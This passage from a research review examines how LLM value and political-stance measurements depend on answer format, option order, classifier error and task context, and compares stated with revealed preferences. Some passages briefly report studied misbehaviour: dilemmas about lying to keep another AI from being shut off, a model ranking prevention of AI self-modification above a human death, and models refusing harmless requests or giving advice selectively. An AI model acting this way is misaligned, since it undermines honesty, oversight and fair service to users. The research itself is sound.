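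Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, show how much can depend on that second run. They gave 20 models 225 short scenarios about cultural values at temperature zero, with at least 30 runs per scenario but only one order of the options. A model's score on each value dimension is the share of its answers at one pole, such as secular rather than sacred. A keyword check identified the option representing that pole in 141 scenarios, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would score 0.91 on those 141 scenarios, regardless of their content.

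Didenko and colleagues chose the fixed order after a pilot found no substantial order effects, but the records don't include the pilot's size or the models it covered. They acknowledge that a preference for one slot would shift a model's score by a constant amount, and they plan to repeat the test in both orders. Their main result is that the ranking of the models stays similar across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. A slot preference that stayed the same under all those conditions would help produce that stability.

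## Do models take the same positions when they write freely?

Swapping the options can reveal a model's preference for a letter, but the model still has to choose from a list. To find out how the list affects its answer, researchers have to remove the list and check whether the model takes the same position.

### Ten writing tasks for each proposition

Röttger and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models from their rewording experiment. They kept the temperature at zero and used the same 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, but removed the four answer options and asked for free text. They used ten prompt templates. One had the model start a personal blog and write a post with its opinion on the proposition, while others asked for an opinion piece or a podcast contribution. Every prompt still told the model to take a "clear stance by either agreeing or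 disagreeing".

GPT-4 classified each reply as agreement, disagreement or neither. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. They differed on five, and GPT-4 matched the final labels for 99 per cent of Mistral's replies and all of GPT-3.5's.

The researchers then compared each model's majority position across the ten templates in each format. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions when it had the list but disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. If changes were independent and equally likely in both directions, all 19 of GPT-3.5's changes would go in the same direction in about one in 260,000 experiments.

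### Agreement bias or disagreement bias?

One explanation is agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. If the list encouraged this bias, removing the list would turn some agreements into disagreements and hardly ever the reverse. But a bias towards disagreement in the writing tasks would have the same effect, because a model that argues against most propositions would rarely switch to agreement. Of the 200 hand-labelled replies, 158 disagreed with the proposition, 32 agreed and ten did neither.

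Reversing the statements would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a model is given "It is acceptable to lie to spare a friend" in one run and "It is unacceptable to lie to spare a friend" in another. Agreeing with both when it has the list would show an agreement bias in that format, and arguing against both in free text would show the opposite bias there. Röttger and colleagues used only the original propositions, so their experiment can't distinguish between the explanations.

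Other evidence makes agreement bias in fixed formats plausible. Didenko and colleagues summarise work by Meyer and colleagues, who compared 56 instruction-tuned models with people on 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction (say, "I am talkative") tended to disagree with those worded in the other (say, "I am quiet"), with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with the opposite set. This shows that models differ in how readily they agree with statements in general, but not that GPT-3.5 or Mistral had an especially strong bias.

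In one of the older studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, Jochen Hartmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a version of the Political Compass Test with the statements negated, and the model looked substantially more centrist than on the original. If its answers had depended only on content, its score should have stayed roughly the same, although the model may also have misread some of the negations.

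The possible bias also affects how to interpret the political shift in free text. Röttger and colleagues found that 66.6 per cent of GPT-3.5's changes on economic propositions, and 70.0 per cent of Mistral's, went from left to right. On social propositions, 84.6 and 69.2 per cent went from authoritarian to libertarian. But a switch from agreement to disagreement is a move to the right if the proposition is left-wing, and to the left if it is right-wing. The shift could therefore reflect the mix of propositions on the test as much as a change in the politics of the replies.

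### The same test without a required stance

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, made a larger comparison and didn't require the models to take a stance in the open-ended version. They collected 156,240 replies to the same 62 propositions from six open models, including Llama 3, Mixtral and OLMo. Each prompt paired one of 21 personas, such as a far-right person or an 81-year-old, with one of 20 instructions, ten of which listed the answer options.

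Without a persona, Llama 3 mostly agreed with the propositions when it was given answer options. In free text, it more often disagreed, refused or stayed neutral. So if the shift that Röttger and colleagues found has the same causes as the shift in Llama 3, the instruction to take a stance can't be the only one.

Wright and colleagues measured the gap between formats with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two formats' shares of agreement, disagreement and neither. If a model's replies split 0.80, 0.20 and 0 with the list, and 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 without it, the distance is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30, so 30 per cent of the replies in one format would have to change category to match the split in the other.

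Chance would produce some distance even if the format made no difference. If a model were evenly divided in both formats and each wording produced an independent answer, ten replies per format would give an average distance of about 0.18. This distance would be smaller for a model whose answers mostly favored one side.

One of the main findings is that the distance between the two formats was much lower for left-leaning personas in all the models. Wright and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that the models lean left by default, but the models may instead play left-wing personas in a more one-sided way. The choice of robustness test can also matter a lot. Changing the persona affected OLMo's listed answers less than those of any other model, yet the distance between OLMo's two formats was generally high.

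Free text also records the reasons a model gives for its position. Wright and colleagues grouped similar sentences from about 70,000 open-ended replies and found 584 recurring arguments. On social values, 32 of these appeared under every political persona, including the argument that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. The personas had chosen very different options from the list, so their choices alone would not have shown this overlap. However, the method discarded 95 per cent of the sentences and may have favoured stock phrases over the arguments that mattered most in each reply.

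### How a classifier distorts the results

A letter needs no interpretation, but a person or program has to decide whether a free reply agrees with a proposition. Suppose a judge labels both agreement and disagreement correctly with probability a. If a share p of the replies really agree, the judge will label this share as agreement:

q = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

If the judge labels both agreements and disagreements with 90 per cent accuracy, a true 50–50 split still appears as 50–50, because the errors in each direction cancel. A true 90–10 split appears as 82–18, because in every 100 replies the judge correctly labels 81 of the 90 agreements and mislabels one of the 10 disagreements as agreement. A model with the same leaning in both formats would therefore look less committed in free text. Collecting more replies doesn't help, because the result settles at 82 per cent instead of 90.

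Unequal errors can even create a leaning. The last column below assumes a judge that recognises every agreement but mistakes one in five disagreements for agreement:

| True share of agreement | Measured share, 90% accuracy on both | Measured share, 100% on agreement and 80% on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 82% | 92% |

Researchers can correct for these errors if they know how often they occur. If the labeller has the same accuracy a on both classes, the true share is p = (q + a − 1)/(2a − 1), where q is the measured share. With an accuracy of 0.9, a measured share of 0.82 corrects to 0.90. The correction requires enough hand-labelled examples of each class. A program that labelled every reply as disagreement would have scored 79 per cent on the 200 replies that Röttger and colleagues labelled. GPT-4 did far better, but the sample contained only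 32 agreements, and even if it labelled all 32 correctly, its error rate on agreements could be as high as about 9 per cent. That is still too low to explain why the majority changed on 19 or 23 propositions.

Wright and colleagues used a less accurate classifier, which matched human labels on 87 per cent of test replies. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, it would turn a 90–10 split into roughly 80–20, adding about 0.10 to the distance between formats even if the model's position hadn't changed.

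### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model expresses the same values when it rates responses, chooses between them and writes its own. They used 5,144 situations from four existing collections: 3,000 conflicts over the use of AI, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, the 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, and 104 longer social situations. Each of the longer situations comes with five ready-made responses, and each of the others comes with two.

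Each model had four tasks:

1. It rated each ready-made response separately, using one of six phrases to express how far it endorsed the response.
2. It chose between two ready-made responses, which the researchers presented in both orders.
3. It wrote a short answer of its own without seeing the ready-made responses.
4. It chose between its own answer and each ready-made response, again in both orders.

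The researchers tested 35 configurations, each an open checkpoint with a fixed prompt format, software and decoding method. Twenty were instruction-tuned or chat configurations, and 15 were base configurations. All ran at temperature zero with one reply per prompt. The first three tasks and a separate 40-item values questionnaire required 978,040 requests in total.

To compare ratings with choices, Chetvergov and colleagues gave a configuration 1 point when it chose the response it had rated higher, 0 when it chose the lower-rated one, and 0.5 when the ratings had tied. They averaged the points within each collection, subtracted 0.5 for chance, and then averaged over the four collections. The median configuration scored +0.228, or about 73 per cent of the possible points, where chance would give 50. All 17 configurations with enough usable data scored above chance in every collection. Ten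 of them, all instruction-tuned, also passed the study's checks on statistical significance, missing data and consistency across collections.

Free answers are harder to compare because they don't contain a choice between the same options. The researchers used other models to convert texts into scores on ten basic values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence and power. They then ranked the values for each configuration and task:

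| Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

The first three figures are medians across 17 configurations, and the last comes from 14. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons when the model had to choose. When it wrote freely, the model focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

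Part of the drop from 0.73 to 0.43 may come from scoring errors. The rating and choice profiles both use value scores for the same ready-made responses, so errors in those scores affect both profiles and can make them look more alike. Free answers are new texts with their own scoring errors, which would lower the correlation even if the model's values were the same.

The researchers' five scoring methods often gave different results for the same free answers. The main method found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found several values in 95.7 per cent. Running one classifier on the answers sentence by sentence and then as whole texts gave a different leading value in about 18 per cent of cases. Human annotators who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately, so some answers may not have an obvious value.

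Chetvergov and colleagues therefore claim less than the correlations might suggest. They would say that a configuration has the same profile across tasks only if at least 80 per cent of the data in each collection had usable value scores. No configuration met this requirement for any pair of tasks, including ratings and choices. They conclude that they lack the data to answer the question, not that the profiles differ.

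The fourth task compares a model's own answer with a ready-made response, without scoring the values in either. A configuration scored +1 when it preferred its own answer in both orders, −1 when it preferred the ready-made response in both, and 0 when its choice depended on the order. All 17 configurations that met the study's criteria preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This suggests that the ready-made responses often left out the answer the model would most readily choose. But a model might also prefer its own text for its style or detail, which this comparison doesn't separate from the position the text expresses.

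### Stances in everyday writing tasks

A request to write can also suggest a position. An opinion column calls for taking a side, while a school essay may call for balance. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using many ordinary requests instead of a few invented ones. The researchers collected 3,916 templates from real conversations with chatbots, removed words that favoured a side and combined the templates with 212 political issues. For example, a request for a positive poem about Donald Trump's indictment became a template for a poem about any of the issues.

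They tested eight models in November 2024, using 1,000 of the templates for each issue and sampling five replies per prompt at T = 1. Llama 3.1 70B classified the replies on a five-point scale from purely favourable to purely critical, with a separate label for refusals. GPT-4o-mini had a majority label on 180 of the 212 issues, which was favourable or critical on 111 and neutral or ambivalent on 69. Its replies about the ethics of abortion were nearly always neutral, while those about gender-inclusive language were mostly favourable.

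These tendencies also affected how well the model followed instructions to take a side. When asked to, GPT-4o-mini wrote favourably about 167 issues and critically about 197. The more often it wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on request (correlation −0.65). This suggests that the default stances are not just accidents of wording.

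The classifier almost never confused the two sides, but it was much worse at judging the strength of a stance. Against 500 hand-labelled replies, it scored 0.77 on macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all labels equally. The score rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged "only" with "mostly" favourable and "only" with "mostly" critical. The results are therefore more reliable for which side a model takes than for how one-sided its texts are.

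The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposes the issue) to 1 (everyone supports it), the models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. Models also lean left on many questionnaires, but Röttger and colleagues didn't include a forced-choice version of IssueBench, so we can't tell from their results whether choosing from a list of answers would have made this leaning stronger or weaker.

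OpenAI and Anthropic both published open-ended tests in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of whether ChatGPT stays objective. According to the company's summary, reproduced in a project directory called the Civic Tech Field Guide, the models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The most common forms of bias were personal opinions, uneven coverage and charged language that escalated the user's own. OpenAI reported 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

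To test a model for political bias, Anthropic gives it pairs of requests to argue opposite sides of an issue. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, one request asks why the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks why it weakens it. Anthropic compares how well the model handles the two requests, and also considers whether it refuses and how it engages with opposing views. The company acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

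A model could do well on this test by writing two equally good essays about the law, and still support the law every time in a forced choice. The two results would be compatible because the essay test measures how fairly the model handles users' requests, not which option it picks when forced to choose.

Scores for paired essays can also depend on who or what grades them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares its Claude grader with GPT-5 on 250 prompts and reports that their scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one reply, while helpful and neutral in tone, hadn't done what the prompt asked. People's judgments of the same texts may also depend on their politics, but Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors at Stanford in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning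 bias in models' discussions of contentious topics. That agreement is better evidence of a slant than either group's judgment alone.

### Does a forced choice shrink or inflate a leaning?

Didenko and colleagues say the direction of the format effect is disputed. They cite the census experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which answers were nearly even after counterbalancing, as evidence that forced choices make leanings look weaker. They cite *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) as evidence that forced choices make leanings look stronger. They also mention a 2024 study in which Jared Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent across formats, and a small check with CDEval, a test of cultural values.

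Kabir and colleagues found that models matched human cultural data better when the format didn't force an answer, which doesn't fit the role this summary gives their work. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) similarly found that American and Chinese models' open-ended answers gave more plausible cultural scores than their closed ones when compared with a 2004 survey of people. The paper takes this as a sign that the open-ended answers represent the models' values more accurately. But a closer match with people doesn't show that an answer is more typical of the model. It also reveals little about how strongly a model leans, since a model could come closer to a moderate population by becoming more moderate.

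The studies in the dispute changed different things and measured different outcomes:

| Study | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Order of the options, with the list kept | Answers close to an even spread |
| Kabir and colleagues | Whether the format forced an answer | Closer match with human cultural data when unforced |
| *LLM-GLOBE* | List or free text | More plausible match with human scores in free text |
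| Moore and colleagues | List or free text | Relatively consistent answers |
| CDEval | List or free text | Five of six GPT-4 texts balanced |
| Röttger and colleagues | List or free text, with a stance required in both | About a third of majority positions reversed |

Only some of these results concern how strongly a model leans, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't compare answers chosen from a list with free text. CDEval's check covered six texts. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from treating different outcomes as the same.

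The direction of an effect can also differ between models. In Libovický's experiment, reasoning before the answer, which is a step towards free text, brought Mistral and Qwen closer to the American averages with sampling but took them further away with greedy decoding. EuroLLM moved further away with sampling and closer with greedy decoding. The questions and the measure of closeness were the same throughout, so neither can explain the reversals.

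The topic probably also matters. If GPT-4o-mini writes neutrally about abortion but favourably about gender-inclusive language, forcing it to choose would make it take a side on abortion that it hadn't taken in its own writing, but might barely change its position on gender-inclusive language. A study could therefore conclude that forced choices exaggerate leanings if it included many issues like abortion, or find little change if it included many like gender-inclusive language.

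Scoring can create a difference between free-text and forced-choice results even when the model's tendencies stay the same. If 46% of free replies to the white-lie question say "yes", 34% say "no" and the rest are neutral, dropping the neutral replies widens the lead for "yes" from 12 percentage points to 15. A judge's errors can shrink the free-text lead, which makes the forced choice look more exaggerated. Letter bias could have the opposite effect, hiding a side that the model would take in free text.

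These differences could explain the dispute, but none of the studies involved varies the format while holding all of them fixed. Free-text answers aren't automatically correct either. Didenko and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues tested ten models on the World Values Survey and found selection bias and unstable answers with every scoring method. The most robust method used the probability that a model assigns to the full wording of each option, not free text.

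The positions models take in free text also depend on the wording of the prompt. Across the ten writing tasks in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the 62 propositions in some tasks and disagreed with them in others, and Mistral did so with ten. When the models chose from a list of answers, the numbers were 23 and 14. The researchers warn that the greater consistency in free text may be a by-product of the models' tendency to disagree there, since a model that nearly always disagrees rarely contradicts itself. Their free-text labels also recorded which side a reply took but not how strongly, so they couldn't place these replies on the Political Compass as they had the multiple-choice answers.

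A clearer test of the format effect would give the same checkpoints each proposition and its reverse, with and without the list, and allow neutral answers in both formats. People would need to label enough replies of each kind to estimate the classifier's errors.

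## Do forced choices predict what a model does in other settings?

A model's stated preference is what it says it values when asked, and its revealed preference is what its choices in concrete cases imply it values. A blog post that argues for honesty is only a statement about honesty, but a model may have to act on that value in a task, such as drafting a message in which a lie would be convenient.

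Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare honesty with kindness, loyalty and privacy in turn, and it ranks honesty first each time. It then gets ten dilemmas in which a friend asks for an opinion and the truth would hurt. In seven of them the model chooses the kind lie, which puts kindness above honesty. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the general question doesn't specify the stakes, whereas in these dilemmas a small lie prevents significant hurt. If the dilemmas had been about hiding a medical error, the same model might have chosen honesty every time. A ranking inferred from dilemmas therefore depends on which dilemmas are used as well as on the model.

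### Turning choices into a ranking

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, compared the two kinds of preference with a method called LitmusValues and a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. They worked in five steps:

1. They condensed the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models into 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity.
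2. They took 1,040 simple questions about AI risk, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each into ten detailed dilemmas with two possible actions, and the researchers drew 3,000 of these at random.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the values supporting each action and sorted them into the 16 classes.
4. The tested models chose an action in each dilemma. The values behind the chosen action scored a win over the values behind the other.
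5. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system from chess, and ranked the values by rating.

In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental medicine that terminally ill children will die without. Reporting the exaggeration counts as a win for truthfulness over protection and collaboration. In the standard Elo formula, a value rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a value with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time.

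Human annotators checked 150 of the dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions (4.25 on a scale from 1 to 5). But this doesn't show that the model chose an action because of those values. The ranking credits every value listed for a chosen action, so a value can rise just because it often appears beside one that influences the model's choices.

For the stated ranking, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions such as "Which is more important to uphold", followed by two values. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones:

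ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation (ρ) between how each model ranked 16 values when asked and how it ranked them in the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas. That difference of 13 places lowers ρ by 0.25 on its own.

The stated rankings were a poor guide to the choices, but the negative correlations are little evidence of an inverse relationship. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 16 items have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so chance would often produce values this far below zero.

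### How a neutral option changes the correlation

The comparison used forced choices on both sides. Mahajan and colleagues repeated it with their 24 models, with and without the options "equal" and "it depends", and left these neutral answers out of the rankings. The rise for Llama 3.1 405B, which appeared earlier, was part of a wider pattern:

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
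|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models and dilemmas were the same in all three rows. To see how the format alone could have this effect, it helps to separate the true relationship between two rankings from the reliability of each. A ranking's reliability is the correlation that two independent measurements of it would have. For ordinary correlations, and roughly for rank correlations, random error shrinks the result:

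observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose an invented model's stated and revealed priorities have a true correlation of 0.9. Its forced answers to general questions where it has no clear priority make the stated ranking unreliable, and letting it answer "equal" removes them. If the model can also answer "it depends" to nearly every dilemma, only a few choices remain to rank 16 values:

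| Neutral answers | Reliability of stated ranking | Reliability of revealed ranking | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Allowed on general questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Allowed on both | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Chance could easily turn a correlation of 0.18 negative. The few dilemmas that still get a definite answer may also be unusual, with extreme stakes that override the model's general priorities.

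This explanation fits what Mahajan and colleagues observed. Some Mistral models with 8 billion parameters gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly kept choosing an action. The collapse in the third row therefore isn't good evidence that these models act against their stated values. The 0.7 doesn't show that the gap wasn't real, either. That stated ranking leaves out every comparison in which the model named no priority, so it isn't direct evidence of how the model will settle a conflict between two values it calls equal.

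The format also affected whether capability was related to how closely a model's rankings matched. Among 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability, the more capable ones tended to have more closely matching rankings when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (ρ = 0.58). The other two formats showed no clear relationship (ρ = −0.20 and −0.04).

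Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and telling the model to follow it strictly in every dilemma. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. One possible reason is that the models had to infer which values each action served, and their inferences may have differed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels.

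### The same choice in a news article or a vlog

Models in use often face a choice in the middle of some other task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects the choice. They asked five models the same two-option questions in five contexts: with no task, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They presented the options in both orders, and the model reasoned within the context before choosing A or B.

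One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested every pair of contexts for a difference in the choices. They found a significant one in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons, where chance would produce about 5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, they also measured the effects of smaller changes:

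| What changed | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the question | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

A model could therefore pass the usual robustness checks, which reword the question or change the temperature, and still answer differently when writing a vlog. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured Global South countries more in vlog scripts and Global North countries more when there was no task.

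In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including gaining money, preventing deaths and preventing changes to an AI. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

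The researchers also fitted a utility μ to each outcome, which is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome, and set the utility of "no change" to zero. The ratio |μ_A/μ_B| is then an exchange rate between outcomes A and B. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

The figure of 2.47 somewhat overstates how unstable the rates are, because it compares the two most extreme contexts. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when a utility is close to zero. If μ_A is 2 and μ_B falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the exchange rate doubles although the model's choices have hardly changed. The changes in rank don't have this problem and are stronger evidence that context matters.

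Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context shifted the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. A vlog script is written in the user's voice, so the model may be writing what it expects a vlogger to think. The distinction matters less for predicting behaviour, since the vlog's audience would hear the same opinion either way.

### Advice, refusals and work

AIRiskDilemmas and the questions in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* describe actions, but the model only picks one of the descriptions. If a model tends to pick whichever option sounds more cautious, it may do so in both the general questions and the dilemmas. The two rankings would then agree, but this tendency might have no effect when the model writes an email or runs a program. Chetvergov and colleagues, for instance, found that models' ratings matched their choices much better than their free answers.

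Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute went further from the questionnaire. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five unnamed leading models choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time. They then looked for effects of these preferences in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Relationship with the model's preferences |
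|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice, more often for less-preferred recipients | Correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions correctly to earn a recipient money | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, mixed or no effect in the others |
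| Completing multi-step research and hacking tasks for a recipient's benefit | No significant effect |

The highest correlation is the least surprising, because "which do you prefer" and "which should I donate to" are nearly the same question in the same format. Dividing a sum of money and refusing to answer are different kinds of output, but they still followed the preferences, so a shared format can't explain the whole relationship.

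The effect on the reading questions was tiny. In the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred. The multi-step tasks used only ten recipients per model, so the experiment could have missed small effects there. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task did depend on who would receive the donation. Forced choices predicted these models' advice well, but it is unsettled whether they predict effort.

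How well a questionnaire predicts a model's behaviour can depend on whether both are tested in the same conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about specific behaviours and then tested those behaviours, while varying settings such as the temperature and system prompt. When both parts took place in one conversation, a model's stated intentions about going along with others correlated at 0.47 with how much it did so. In separate conversations the correlation was −0.07, so answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour that followed.

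For honesty, which the researchers tested by looking at how models expressed and revised their confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relationship across all the tasks once the conversations were separate.

A questionnaire might also predict which of several models will behave more cautiously or write longer replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about typical model behaviour, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Contreras then collected 2,500 free-text replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only weakly with the human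 ratings, averaging 0.09 across five traits, with a high of 0.40 for verbosity.

Unreliable ratings explain only part of this. For caution, the ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of up to about 0.78, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

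Contreras concludes that self-description and behaviour are largely separate in current models, but some of the gap may come from the switch from closed questions to free text. Most of the closed questions used a five-point agreement scale, and some offered four possible reactions to a scenario. The models' rankings on these two types were unrelated even when the questions covered the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). If switching between closed formats can change the rankings this much, the low correlation with free text doesn't necessarily mean that models describe themselves wrongly.

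Chiu and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they compared 28 models' LitmusValues ratings with their scores on HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests. Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with the safety score, where chance would produce about one. These correlations ranged from 0.51 for privacy to −0.55 for sustainability. But many of the models come from the same families, and a company that puts more effort into training its models to refuse harmful requests may also make them favour privacy in dilemmas. Because the researchers examined 16 values at once, the six correlations also need testing on new models.

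### Making the prediction first

A better test would record the forced-choice scores before collecting any behaviour. For example, to find out whether white-lie items predict honesty in ordinary writing, a researcher could score 30 checkpoints on the items, with the options in both orders, and publish the scores with a prediction that higher-scoring checkpoints will deceive less often. Each checkpoint would then write messages for users in new conversations, in situations where a lie would help. The prompts wouldn't list options or mention honesty, and the people labelling the messages wouldn't know the scores.

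The score would also have to predict honesty better than simpler methods do, such as assuming that models from the same company are equally honest. The researcher should check whether a checkpoint's honesty in half of the writing tasks predicts its honesty in the other half. If it doesn't, no questionnaire could predict honesty in those tasks either, and a low correlation would be little evidence against the white-lie items.

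Some methods allow more exact predictions than a ranking does. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how probable the unknown facts are and what it would decide, then work out how much weight on each possible error would best explain its decisions. Suppose a model recommends treatment when it puts the chance of an illness at 20 per cent, but not at 15 per cent. If it weighs how bad each error would be by how probable it is, the first decision implies that it treats a missed illness as at least 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.80/0.20), and the second implies at most 5.7 times (0.85/0.15). The model should then recommend treatment for any new patient whose risk it puts at 30 per cent, including when it writes a full letter to the patient's doctor instead of choosing from two options. A letter advising against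 treatment would count against the estimate.

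## When do the answers support a claim about beliefs or values?

A forced-choice test that predicted a model's advice and refusals would be useful whatever researchers called the thing it measured. If they call it a "belief" or a "value", they are claiming something more, and how much more depends on what they think a belief is, which philosophers dispute even for people. If a checkpoint picks the white lie in both orders of the options and under ten wordings, that result is stronger evidence of a belief on some accounts than on others.

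### A stable pattern across situations

On a dispositional account, valuing something means having a stable tendency to act and react in certain ways across many situations. A model that valued kindness above honesty would pick the lie on the test item, and would also soften its criticism of a user's poem and leave a hurtful detail out of a letter. One greedy answer covers only one of these situations and gives no information about how strong the tendency is.

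Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, deliberately produced such a pattern. They trained six versions of each of ten open models, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version's training data expressed one belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am capable". They then gave each version a forced-choice test with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. The software recorded the reply with the highest average log-probability per token, without the model generating any text, so the result was as deterministic as a greedy answer.

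The training data contained only immediate thoughts, but the test also asked about other things, such as how the respondent would cope or explain what had happened. On the five kinds of question not covered in training, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent (chance) to between 31 and 41 per cent. The researchers also tested three of the models on unrelated tasks and found that the training affected those too. On factual questions that both versions could answer, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one.

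The change in behaviour makes the forced choices much more persuasive than they would be alone. But the shift in choices shrank to between 44 and 88 per cent of its size when the researchers removed the system prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the shift came from replies that had become more probable regardless of the situation. This might reflect a very general belief or a raised probability for a certain kind of sentence. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only in a functional sense, to mean a pattern of responses that behaves as a psychological theory says a belief does.

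### The best explanation of behaviour as a whole

Interpretationists hold that a being has whichever beliefs and desires make the best overall sense of what it says and does. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed versions of this view in the 1970s (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson held that an interpreter has to start by assuming that the subject is mostly right, at least about obvious things such as whether it is raining. Lewis suggested attributing to the subject the errors we would have made with its evidence and training.

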